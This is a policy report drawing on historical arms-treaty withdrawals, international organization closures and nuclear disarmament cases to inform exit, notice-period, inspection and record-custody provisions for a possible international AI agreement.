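The six cases below show what governments did before and after leaving arms agreements. In most of them, at least one state went on to build what the agreement had banned or capped. There are three possible explanations. The exit may have caused the build-up, in which case plans and budgets should follow the notice of withdrawal, particularly in countries that had no such plans before. The exit may have revealed a build-up that the government had already chosen, in which case its designs and contracts should predate the notice. Or a common threat may have caused both, in which case the states facing it should have left and armed at about the same time, while other states did neither. More than one explanation can apply to the same case.

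### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships, and Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each. Japan's navy wanted the same upper limit for everyone, and on 29 December 1934 the Japanese government gave two years' notice that it would end the treaty. A second agreement, on smaller warships, was also due to expire at the end of 1936.

The powers met in London in December 1935, during the notice period, to negotiate. Britain and the United States refused Japan parity, and Japan walked out in January. Britain, the United States and France then signed a weaker treaty, which capped the size of each ship instead of the size of each fleet and let them raise the caps if a country outside the treaty exceeded them.

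Japan and Britain also prepared to build battleships before the naval treaty limits ended. In the autumn of 1934, before its government gave notice of withdrawal, the Japanese navy asked for designs for what became the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits ended, and Japan began building the *Yamato* that November.

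The early designs suggest that Japan's exit revealed a choice it had already made. Finke adds that several parties had violated the treaty, some only in spirit, before it ended. The other navies also had reasons to build. The US Congress had authorized a fleet up to the full treaty limits in March 1934, and Britain had old battleships and faced a rearming Germany.

Japan's exit itself probably mattered most in 1938. The Washington treaty had required the powers to tell each other the size of every new battleship, but that duty had lapsed. When Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above 35,000 tons, Japan refused. The three countries assumed, correctly, that it was building larger ones, and raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

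### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, about two weeks after the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. The agency's samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea attributed its decision to American military exercises and the agency's alleged bias.

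The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the three months ran out. Under a 1994 deal, the North shut down its plutonium reactor and let inspectors monitor the site in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. One day was too short for the warning to be useful to other parties. Finke recounts that North Korea cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the agency as its reasons. Many other parties do not recognize the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be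 in violation of the treaty.

The agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the council imposed no sanctions. Talks among six countries began that August. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017, as the sanctions became stricter. South Korea and Japan, which had the most to fear, stayed in the treaty.

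The undeclared plutonium is strong evidence that North Korea wanted the option of a bomb well before it left. But its reactor stood idle for eight years under inspection and restarted within weeks of the exit, so the exit both revealed an intention and removed a restraint that had been working. Fear of an American attack may have motivated both the programme and the exit, and the sequence of events does not rule that out.

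### The United States and the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001, the United States announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. In a statement quoted by Finke, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the development of protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

During the six months' notice of US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and Russia negotiated over offensive weapons rather than the treaty. In May 2002 they agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by the end of 2012. The United States meanwhile prepared a missile defence site in Alaska, and began building the silos on 15 June 2002, two days after the withdrawal took effect.

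Russia called the exit a mistake. The day after it took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. START II had never entered into force, so Russia gave up a future limit without changing its existing missiles.

Congress made national missile defence official policy in 1999, before the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The build-up that followed was small, with 44 interceptors in place by the end of 2017. The withdrawal looks like a fairly clear case of a state leaving an agreement to follow a policy it had already chosen.

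The effect on Russia of the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is harder to judge. Both countries' strategic arsenals went on shrinking for years, and in 2010 there was very little sign of an arms race. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a hypersonic glider designed to evade missile defences, and blamed the American withdrawal. That explanation suited Putin, and research on the glider went back to Soviet times, but a country that expects its rival's defences to improve does have a reason to finish such a weapon.

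### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile. The Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, citing that missile. It also complained that the treaty left China free to build such weapons.

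When the United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, it suspended its obligations immediately, and Russia announced that it would do the same. The six-month notice period therefore did not delay preparations for new missiles, and neither side used it for serious negotiation. The treaty ended on 2 August, and the United States tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later. Congress had already authorized research on such a missile in 2017.

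Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region before the United States did. NATO dismissed the promise because it believed Russia had already deployed some. The United States took a launcher for missiles of this range to the Philippines in April 2024. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro that November, and in August 2025 it announced that its moratorium was over, citing American deployments.

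According to the United States, Russia's build-up preceded and caused the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty. The United States had begun research on its own missiles before it gave notice, but it could not lawfully have tested or deployed them while the treaty bound it. It was also concerned about China's missiles, which would have been a reason to build its own even if Russia had complied.

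### New START, from suspension to expiry

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, but its inspections stopped long before its limits ended. The two countries paused inspections during the pandemic. Russia halted them in August 2022, then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) reports that Putin mainly blamed Western support for Ukraine, and that the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, although neither could now properly check whether the other did.

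New START expired on 5 February 2026 without either party withdrawing. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. They had known the expiry date for five years, far longer than any notice period in these cases, and still had no replacement. Putin offered to keep respecting the central limits while they worked on one, but Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China.

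Shortly after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned in *(Just Like) New START is Over* a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders discussed nuclear weapons at an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but as of December there were still no negotiations on limits.

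It is too early to say whether the expiry has caused a build-up. The Arms Control Association says the major nuclear powers are racing to improve, and in some cases expand, their arsenals, and that progress on disarmament has been lacking for more than 15 years. China had no treaty limit on the size of its arsenal and roughly doubled it between 2020 and 2025, which gives the United States a reason to want more weapons whatever Russia does. One early sign of a build-up would be either former party adding warheads to its existing missiles, which is much faster than building new ones.

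### The landmine convention and the neighbours

The naval, ABM, INF and New START agreements had few parties, so they provide little evidence about whether one exit leads to another. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, had 166 members when five of them left. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

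Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). They cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice.

The other members objected during those months. At their annual meeting in December 2025, they expressed "regret" in the final report. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. None of the five withdrawing states reconsidered, and the other members imposed no penalty beyond criticism.

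Some of the preparation began before the notices of withdrawal. In 2024 the Baltic states decided to build a common defence line along their borders with Russia and Belarus. The plan includes anti-personnel mines, but only for use during hostilities. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) reports that the first bunkers and anti-tank barriers are in place.

The states could not acquire the mines themselves until they had left the convention, which bans making or storing them. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania would start production in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland. Finland plans to buy a million mines by 2028 for about €100 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Poland is also planning large-scale production, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots*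 (2026).

Five of the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia left the Ottawa Treaty. Norway, the sixth, is among the 162 remaining members counted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). If governments were mainly copying each other, the exits would probably have spread further by now, at least to Sweden and Denmark. Members of parliament in Norway, Sweden and Denmark have called for withdrawal, as ICRC's *Why Nordic governments must uphold the global ban on anti personnel mines* (2026) notes, but all three countries have so far stayed in.

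A common threat fits this pattern better than imitation does, but the threat alone did not decide whether a state left. Norway faces the same neighbour, and its foreign minister told Fouche of Reuters in April 2025 that it would stay because the global stigma against mines mattered. The five also did not act independently. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal together in March 2025, and Finland announced its plan two weeks later. Finland had been considering withdrawal since at least December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, but leaving alongside others probably made the decision easier.

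The convention bars a member at war from leaving until the war ends, and this rule seems to have hastened the exits. Ukraine, unable to leave under the rule, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, but the other members replied that the text does not allow suspension. Delval and Rogers argue that the five states left when they did because they still lawfully could. Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns* quotes Finland's prime minister as saying that the country faced no immediate military threat and wanted to prepare.

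Founders of an AI agreement might want a similar rule, such as a ban on leaving during an investigation into secret training. The landmine case suggests that members who expect a crisis would leave before it starts. Their early exit would give the other members more time to respond than an exit during the crisis, but the agreement would also lose some members who would never have needed to leave.

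### What the order of events can settle

In every case except perhaps New START, at least one government had chosen or begun preparing some of its build-up before the formal exit. This is evidence against the idea that withdrawal itself starts an arms race between states that were content with the limits. But exits are not harmless, since North Korea's reactor, the American missile test of 2019 and the new mine production could not go ahead until the limits were gone.

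Dates are also weaker evidence than they look, because governments plan ahead. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, so it must have designed them during the notice period. An exit can therefore cause work that starts before it, and even before the notice if officials already expect one. Separating the explanations properly would require knowing what each government would have built if the treaty had survived. Historians can partly work this out for Japan, but most of the relevant papers on New START and the landmine convention are presumably still secret.

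A more basic problem with the sample is that all six cases were included because a state left or a treaty lapsed. States tend to leave arms treaties when relations are already bad, so build-ups would be common in such a group even if exits had no effect. Build-ups also happen without exits. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union added thousands of strategic warheads while both were parties to SALT I, which capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. A fair test would compare rivals who left an agreement with similar rivals who stayed. The closest these cases come is a comparison of one country, North Korea, before and after 2003.

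### How quickly the leavers moved

The cases are more useful on timing. The table leaves out New START, since there is no comparable step to date yet.

| Leaver and weapon | Limits ended | First visible step afterwards | Weapon available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, battleships | December 1936 | *Yamato* laid down, November 1937 | In service, December 1941 |
| United States, missile defence | June 2002 | Silo construction, two days later | First interceptor in its silo, July 2004 |
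| North Korea, nuclear weapons | January 2003 | Reactor restarted, February 2003 | First test, October 2006 |
| United States, INF missiles | August 2019 | Test flight, 16 days later | First battery delivered, December 2022 |
| Finland, landmines | January 2026 | Purchase plans reported, October 2026 | Full order due by 2028 |

The first step came within weeks in three cases and within a year in the other two. Producing something usable took roughly two to five years, even for states that had prepared. Other governments therefore had time to respond after the exit, so a short notice period did less damage than it might have.

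An AI agreement would not have that cushion. On the earlier figures, the first forbidden training run would take about a month with 100,000 chips and would produce the capability itself. The INF case is the most worrying precedent because a government was free to prepare throughout the notice period and acted within days of its end. A state that did the same with a training run could have its new model before the others had agreed on a response.

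### Notice, inspections and penalties

North Korea was the only state to change its mind during a notice period. It suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 after direct talks with the United States, the country it feared, and a later deal gave it oil and the prospect of reactors. Ten years later, it relied on the old notice to withdraw. An AI agreement could prevent this by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that any new notice must run for the full period. It would also have to bar a state that has given notice from suspending its other duties, or the notice period would achieve no more than it did under the INF Treaty.

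Japan's two years' notice gave the remaining powers time to negotiate a weaker agreement. For AI, this may be the more realistic use of a notice period, since the remaining members would quickly have to settle which limits they still want.

Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty and the disputes over exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. But the Washington treaty had a withdrawal clause, and Japan used it, so it is an odd precedent for omitting one. It better supports a long initial period in which nobody may leave.

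In all six cases, on-site inspections had either stopped before the exit was complete or never existed. The naval treaties and the landmine convention had no inspectors, and the ABM Treaty relied on satellites. INF inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. North Korea expelled its inspectors shortly before leaving, and Russia stopped New START inspections three and a half years before the limits expired. A notice period in an AI agreement would depend on inspectors working on site until the exit was complete. Founders should expect a state that means to leave to shut out the inspectors first, and should let the other members start their response as soon as it does.

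New START's limits nominally remained in place after its inspections stopped, and satellites can still count missile silos and submarines. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing, so a promise to respect a training cap without inspections would provide much less assurance.

There is hardly any evidence on how well penalties work, because only North Korea faced serious ones. They did not bring it back into the treaty, though they may have slowed its weapons program. The Security Council imposed its sanctions 45 months after North Korea left, by which time the country already had a bomb and there was much less left to prevent. This is a reason for members of an AI agreement to settle penalties in advance and have them start without a vote.

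## Case studies of organizations that closed

Most of the arms agreements above had no offices, staff or bank accounts, so their end left little to divide. An AI agency would have all of these, as well as records that other governments and criminals would want. The five cases below, from 1946 to 2007, are organizations whose members or parent body had to decide what would happen to such things. Other organizations end without a decision. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recounts that after Germany withdrew from several European river commissions in November 1936, those for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again, but nobody formally dissolved them.

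### The League of Nations

The League of Nations closed in an orderly way, largely because its successor, the United Nations, was already operating. Delegates from the 35 remaining member states met in Geneva in April 1946 and dissolved the League. From 19 April, it existed only to wind up its affairs.

The League's founding treaty did not say how to dissolve it, so the delegates relied on a general power to deal with any matter within the League's sphere of action. They also dissolved the Permanent Court of International Justice, although some parties to the court's statute were not members of the League. *The League of Nations Report of the New Zealand Delegates* (Knowles and Laking, 1946) mentions some discussion of whether the League had the power to do this, but the delegates wanted a tidy ending and went ahead. If a major power had wanted to keep the League alive, the lack of a dissolution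 clause could have become a serious problem.

The League of Nations Assembly appointed a nine-member board to liquidate the League. The board decided by majority vote, could make agreements on the League's behalf and had to report to the members every three months. Much of its work was easier because UN and League officials had already negotiated a plan for the League's property, and British officials had drafted the resolutions.

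The UN took over the League of Nations' buildings, furniture, library and archives on 1 August 1946. It paid more than 46 million Swiss francs for the fixed assets, according to the historian Mumby. League members shared the value in proportion to their total contributions since the League began, minus anything they still owed, and those that had joined the UN received their share as a credit with the UN. The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations* (1946) also let the League use its old offices free of charge until it had finished closing down.

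The dissolution resolution required members and former members to pay what they owed, though the board could accept less in return for prompt payment. Unpaid contributions fell from 29.5 million francs in August 1946 to 11.1 million the following April, according to *Board of Liquidation*, a note in the journal *International Organization*. Some of that drop may have come from the board accepting less, but several states in arrears also wanted to settle so that they could share in the assets on equal terms. An AI body with valuable property could use the same incentive to collect unpaid dues, including from members that had already left.

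The League had given its remaining officials notice to the end of July 1946. Many of those in technical work became UN employees and stayed at the same desks. The UN refused to run the League's pension fund, so the League Assembly asked the International Labour Organization (ILO) to do it. ILO members that had belonged to the League would cover any shortfall.

By the start of 1947 only twenty officials were left, which Mumby gives as one reason the work took so long. The board dissolved itself in July 1947, and the last three officials finished in October, eighteen months after the League officially closed. A tax lawsuit in the United States continued after that, and the League's agent for the case sent the members a final notice in January 1948.

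The most difficult issue was a duty that continued after the League dissolved. The League had supervised how certain states governed former German and Ottoman territories under "mandates". In April 1946 those states, except Japan, which had left the League, promised to keep governing the territories under the old terms until they had agreed new ones with the UN. New Zealand declared that the League's end did not reduce New Zealand's obligations to the people of Western Samoa or increase its rights there.

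South Africa made a similar promise about South West Africa, now Namibia. In 1949 it stopped reporting to the UN on the territory, arguing that the mandate had lapsed with the League. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that South Africa's obligations continued, but Namibia did not become independent until 1990. Members of a closing AI agency might promise to keep to its training cap, but that promise would be about as unreliable as South Africa's unless a successor had the right to inspect them.

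### The Tin Council and its creditors

The International Tin Council tried to steady tin prices by buying the metal when prices were low, largely with borrowed money, and selling it when they were high. On 24 October 1985 the council ran out of credit and stopped trading, owing about £900 million to banks and metal brokers, according to Mallory's *Conduct Unbecoming* (1990). The price of tin fell sharply, and tens of thousands of miners lost their jobs.

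Its founders had not planned for this. They gave the council no power to borrow in the first tin agreement, and assumed that if it closed it could always pay its debts by selling its tin. The second agreement let the council borrow but was based on the same assumption. The council also struggled to change course, because most decisions needed two-thirds of the producing countries' votes and two-thirds of the consuming countries' votes. Its manager therefore kept buying tin until nobody would lend him any more money.

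Hansard (1986), the official record of the British Parliament, shows that Britain offered to pay its share of the debts and called on the other members to do the same. Talks with the creditors failed in March 1986 after some producing countries refused. A minister then told Parliament that Britain would not take on the debts alone (Hansard, 1986).

The creditors first asked the High Court in London, where the council had its headquarters, to wind the council up like an insolvent company. The court refused because the council was not an English company. The creditors then asked for a receiver, an outsider who would collect any money the members owed the council. The court refused again because it would have had to interpret a treaty between states. No bankruptcy procedure existed for an organization of this kind, and none has been created since that would cover an AI agency by default.

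The creditors persuaded the court to make the council disclose its assets. It had a little over £100,000 in its administrative account, and its members, mainly Nigeria and Zaire, owed it £5.7 million. The creditors obtained the cash in July 1988, and the council then had to dismiss its staff.

The creditors mainly claimed that the member states themselves owed the money. They argued that the council was only a name under which the members traded, that the members were liable alongside it as partners would be, or that it had acted as their agent. The House of Lords' *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989) rejected all three arguments. English law had given the council the legal capacities of a company, so the council alone was party to its contracts. The creditors also claimed that international law made members liable unless the treaty said otherwise. Lord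 Templeman found no plausible evidence of such a rule and added that English courts could not have enforced one.

He also pointed out that if every member had been liable for the whole debt, the creditors would have collected it from Britain, which would then have had to recover shares from more than twenty other governments. Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but regretted it. He thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice" and that the governments should pay in proportion to their contributions to the tin stock.

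The ruling does not settle the question for every organization. It depended on English legislation, and one of the three judges in the lower court had found the members liable. A court in the country that hosted an AI agency might agree with him.

In December 1989 the creditors accepted £182.5 million. Mallory says this covered about 40% of their claims, but his own figure of £513 million for the claims gives 36%. Britain agreed to pay up to £31.79 million of the total, according to Hansard (1990). The tin agreement had expired in June 1989, and the council then had no funds or duties, and its only employee was a chairman who could call its members together. It was formally dissolved on 31 July 1990 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Exchange of Notes terminating the Headquarters Agreement*, 1990), nearly five years after the default.

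The council's useful statistical work survived under the UN's trade and development agency, which ran it with money from a trust fund while governments planned a permanent study group. Their draft rules for the group, published in the Tractatenblad's *Terms of Reference of the International Tin Study Group* (1990), barred it from trading in tin or taking on debts to do so.

An AI inspectorate would owe mainly salaries and rent, but a joint AI project could owe billions for chips, buildings and electricity. The project's founders could avoid litigation like the Tin Council's by capping what it may borrow and fixing in advance what share of its debts each member guarantees, so that lenders know who would repay them.

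An international AI project would also need rules on what it may pledge as security for loans. The Tin Council had pledged much of its tin to banks, which could sell it when the council defaulted. If an AI project pledged its chips, a bank could end up selling them to the state whose departure had caused the default. Pledging model weights would be worse, because a lender that took possession of them could keep a copy after being repaid.

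### Intelsat's interim deal and its sale

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. By 1964 the United States had a large lead in the technology but wanted an international system, partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. That year it agreed interim terms with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The terms favoured the United States, which promised in exchange to renegotiate them later.

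Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar body for AI, explains how the interim terms worked. Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17% in total, taken proportionally from the founders, so the American share could not fall below about 50%:

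60.1% × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 49.9%.

Forethought gives the guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, slightly more than this calculation yields. With either figure, important decisions needed American consent, but the United States could not make them alone, because they required its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. This stopped the Europeans from blocking those decisions indefinitely, because Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

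The interim agreement also set out how it would be replaced. The governing committee had to report on the alternatives, and the United States had to call a conference. The new terms had to protect members' investments and let every party help decide policy. Negotiations opened in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and ended the American company COMSAT's management of the system after a transition lasting until 1979.

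An interim agreement could suit AI, because governments might accept terms for a few years that they would never accept permanently, but nine years would be far too long. The founders would also need to decide what happens if the renegotiation fails. If the interim terms continue, the state they favour has little reason to compromise. If they expire, every member knows the date in advance and can prepare for a race, as in Finke's objection to fixed end dates. A better default might be for voting shares to shift automatically towards the other members after, say, two years, while the limits and inspections continue.

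Intelsat's founders also had an easier task than the United States and China would have today. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized they lacked the technology. The Soviet Union stayed outside and launched its own system in 1971, but it remained small. China already trains capable AI models and would have less reason to accept a junior position, even temporarily.

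By the 1990s Intelsat was losing business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the United States had less interest in supporting it after the Cold War. The members privatized it in 2001. The satellites, contracts and most of the staff went to a new company, and the national telecoms operators that had invested in Intelsat received shares. A small treaty organization remained to make sure the company kept serving every region without discrimination, including poor countries that had few other connections. Dijkstra and Debre say it has an annual assembly and fewer than a dozen staff.

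The company has since changed owners several times and went through bankruptcy proceedings that began in 2020, so the treaty body was supervising owners the founding states had never chosen. The same could happen to a joint AI project that its members sold. They might require safety testing and fair access in the terms of sale, but a dozen officials could not check whether an AI company was testing its models properly. The members would also need a right to block later sales, or a company from a state that had left the project could buy the model weights.

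### CoCom and the gap before its successor

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a useful precedent for a body that decides who may buy advanced chips. From 1950, the United States and its allies used it to restrict sales of weapons and sensitive technology, including computers, to communist countries. It had no founding treaty and only a small secretariat in Paris, so its closure raised few questions about property or debts.

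The 17 members of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. They promised to keep using its lists of restricted goods in their own export controls, but they lost CoCom's main benefit, the ability to veto each other's sales of listed goods to the target countries.

Governments agreed in December 1995 to create CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and approved its basic rules in July 1996, 27 months after CoCom had ended. Its 33 founding members included Russia, which had been one of CoCom's targets. Each member decides for itself what to export and tells the others about certain sales and refusals.

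The rules were weaker partly because the members no longer had a common enemy, and because a veto would hardly have worked in a group that included Russia. Closing CoCom before agreeing on a replacement probably also made strong rules harder to get. Each government was then free to decide for itself, and any that preferred this had only to wait.

If chip controls lapsed for 27 months, a state that had been unable to buy chips could build at least two large data centres, one after the other, even if each took twelve months, Finke's upper figure. Members that want to replace an AI body would therefore do better to keep the old controls in force until the new ones start. They would have to agree to this in the founding treaty, because a member that wants weaker controls has no reason to accept it later.

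### The archives of the Iraq inspectors

Of the five bodies, UNMOVIC was the most like an AI inspectorate. The UN Security Council created it in December 1999 to check that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Its inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, when they left just before the American-led invasion. They never went back, but UNMOVIC stayed open for another four years, studying satellite images and organizing what it had learned.

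The Security Council closed UNMOVIC, the UN weapons inspection body for Iraq, on 29 June 2007 with immediate effect. Russia abstained because it first wanted a formal finding on whether Iraq still had banned weapons. No other body took over the inspections. Iraqi oil money had paid for UNMOVIC, and the Council sent most of what remained to the Iraqi government.

The records were harder to deal with because they contained details of how Iraq had made its weapons and information that governments had supplied in confidence. The Council told the Secretary-General to keep such material under strict control and to report within three months on what he had arranged, but it did not order the material's destruction.

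During the clear-out that August, staff in UNMOVIC's New York office found a container that an old inventory listed as phosgene, a poison gas. Inspectors had brought it from Iraq in 1996. Tests showed that it was a harmless solvent, but UNMOVIC had evidently lost track of what it was storing. An AI agency should complete its first full inventory before the month in which it closes.

UNMOVIC also offers a precedent for giving members different levels of access to a sensitive record. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members of the Security Council received all of it, while the ten elected members got a version without the details that could help someone build a weapon. UNMOVIC later published a long history of Iraq's programmes with similar passages removed. The five permanent members already had nuclear weapons,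 so the nuclear details were little use to them. An AI agency could apply the same principle to test results, but its other members might well resent a rule that gave the fullest information to the states with the strongest models.

### Planned and sudden closures

The table leaves out the many smaller differences between the five bodies.

| Body | Who ended it | Time taken | Successor | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
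| League of Nations | Its members | 18 months from dissolution to the last official's departure | Already working | Members stayed liable for arrears |
| Tin Council | Its members, after it defaulted | Nearly 5 years from default to dissolution | Planned, with narrower powers | Lawsuits, then partial payment |
| Intelsat | Its members | Sale completed in 2001 | A company and a small treaty body | Debts passed to the company |
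| CoCom | Its members | About 4 months from decision to closure | 27 months later, with weaker rules | Little to settle |
| UNMOVIC | UN Security Council | Immediate, except for the archives | None | Most of the remainder went to Iraq |

A slow legal closure does little harm if the important work has already moved to another body. The League existed legally until late 1947, but the UN had taken over most of its technical work by the previous autumn. CoCom closed much faster but left a longer gap in its work. For an AI agency, the treaty could require inspections to continue under the old rules until a successor's inspectors are on site, or until a fixed final date if there is no successor.

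These examples probably make closing an AI agency look easier than it would be. Members of the League, CoCom and Intelsat broadly agreed that it was time to close, and the Security Council could end the Iraq inspectors' work with one vote. An AI agency might instead close because its two main members had fallen out, and they would then be unlikely to agree on a liquidation board or on who should keep the files. The Tin Council is the closest of the five to that situation, and its members could not agree on a rescue even though only money was at stake.

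### What an AI agency would have to hand over

An AI agency would hold some things similar to what these bodies left behind. The right-hand column gives the main way the AI version would be harder to deal with.

| Held by an AI agency | Nearest precedent | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chips and data centres | League buildings in Geneva | The host country could use them for forbidden training |
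| Contracts for chips and electricity | Tin Council debts | The sums could be far larger |
| Locations and chip counts of data centres | UNMOVIC site files | They could serve as a target list in a war |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | UNMOVIC weapons files | They may show how to draw out the same abilities from later models |
| Known ways around a model's safeguards | None close | They stay useful for as long as anyone runs the model |
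| Members' promise to keep to a training cap | League mandates | A breach could succeed within weeks |

Destroying all the records would prevent their theft, but it would also deprive a successor agency of the baseline it needs. If the old agency had counted 80,000 chips in a country and its successor found 60,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 20,000. Without the earlier count, they would have to start again. The records might also be the only proof that a member had broken the rules before the agency closed.

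Different kinds of record probably need different treatment. Site data could go to a custodian under seal, which only a successor agency could open. Before closing, the agency could tell each developer about the weaknesses it had found in that developer's models and then delete its own record of them. This would not work for models whose weights are public, since the developer cannot repair copies that other people already have. For those models, a sealed record is of some use to future defenders, but anyone who stole it could exploit the weaknesses at once.

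The custodian has to agree in advance. The UN declined to run the League's pension fund, so the League's resolution set out what the board should do if the ILO refused as well. An AI treaty could name a first and a second custodian and get the consent of both before the treaty takes effect. A single member state would be a poor choice for either role, because the others would assume it was reading the files.

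Departing staff would also take much of this knowledge with them, and AI companies and governments would want to hire them. The last tin agreement forbade officials to reveal information about the council's work unless the council authorized it. Such a rule is hard to apply after the council closes, since nobody is left to give permission or act on a breach. Members of an AI agency could write the duty of secrecy into their national laws so that it outlasts the agency, and pay former inspectors for a period when they may not work for an AI developer.

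Closing an organization costs money at a time when members may have stopped paying. The League of Nations' liquidators could draw on reserve funds, whereas the International Tin Council had to dismiss its staff as soon as creditors had taken its cash. If that happened to an AI agency, nobody would guard the servers that held its test results. Its founders could put a year's closing costs into a separate fund at the start and get the host country to protect it from creditors by law.

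## Case studies of nuclear material and equipment

An AI agency that closed would have to dispose of sensitive files, but a member that withdrew would still have its chips and model weights. The nearest precedent for dealing with chips and weights is nuclear material and the equipment that produces it. Governments have tried several ways to prevent that material and equipment from being used for weapons when a state disarms or leaves an arrangement.

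Most of the material in these cases is uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounts, seals, cameras and inspections to check that states do not divert such material. It calls these measures safeguards.

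An AI agency would worry most about a powerful member that leaves on bad terms and keeps everything, and none of the four cases below quite matches that. South Africa and Ukraine disarmed to join a treaty. The United States left the Iran deal, but Iran held the uranium. Britain left Euratom on negotiated terms. North Korea, which gave nothing back, comes closest.

### South Africa: inspectors arrive after the destruction

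South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and had made the uranium core for a seventh. Its president ordered their destruction in February 1990. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), technicians took the uranium out of the weapons, melted it down and returned it to the country's atomic energy corporation by 6 September 1991. Ten days later South Africa signed a safeguards agreement, and inspections began in November.

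The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* recounts that South Africa's first declaration to inspectors did not mention the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme on 24 March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying its documents.

The inspectors had not seen the dismantling, so they checked the uranium account. An enrichment plant splits the uranium it takes in into an enriched product and depleted waste. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to end up in one or the other, so the mass of the product is

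M = F × (x − z) / (y − z).

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and produces uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.30% uranium-235, the plant should have made 458 kg of product. If the waste contains 0.32%, it should have made 436 kg. An error of 0.02 percentage points in measuring the waste could therefore hide 22 kg of product, which is close to the amount the IAEA usually treats as enough for a bomb.

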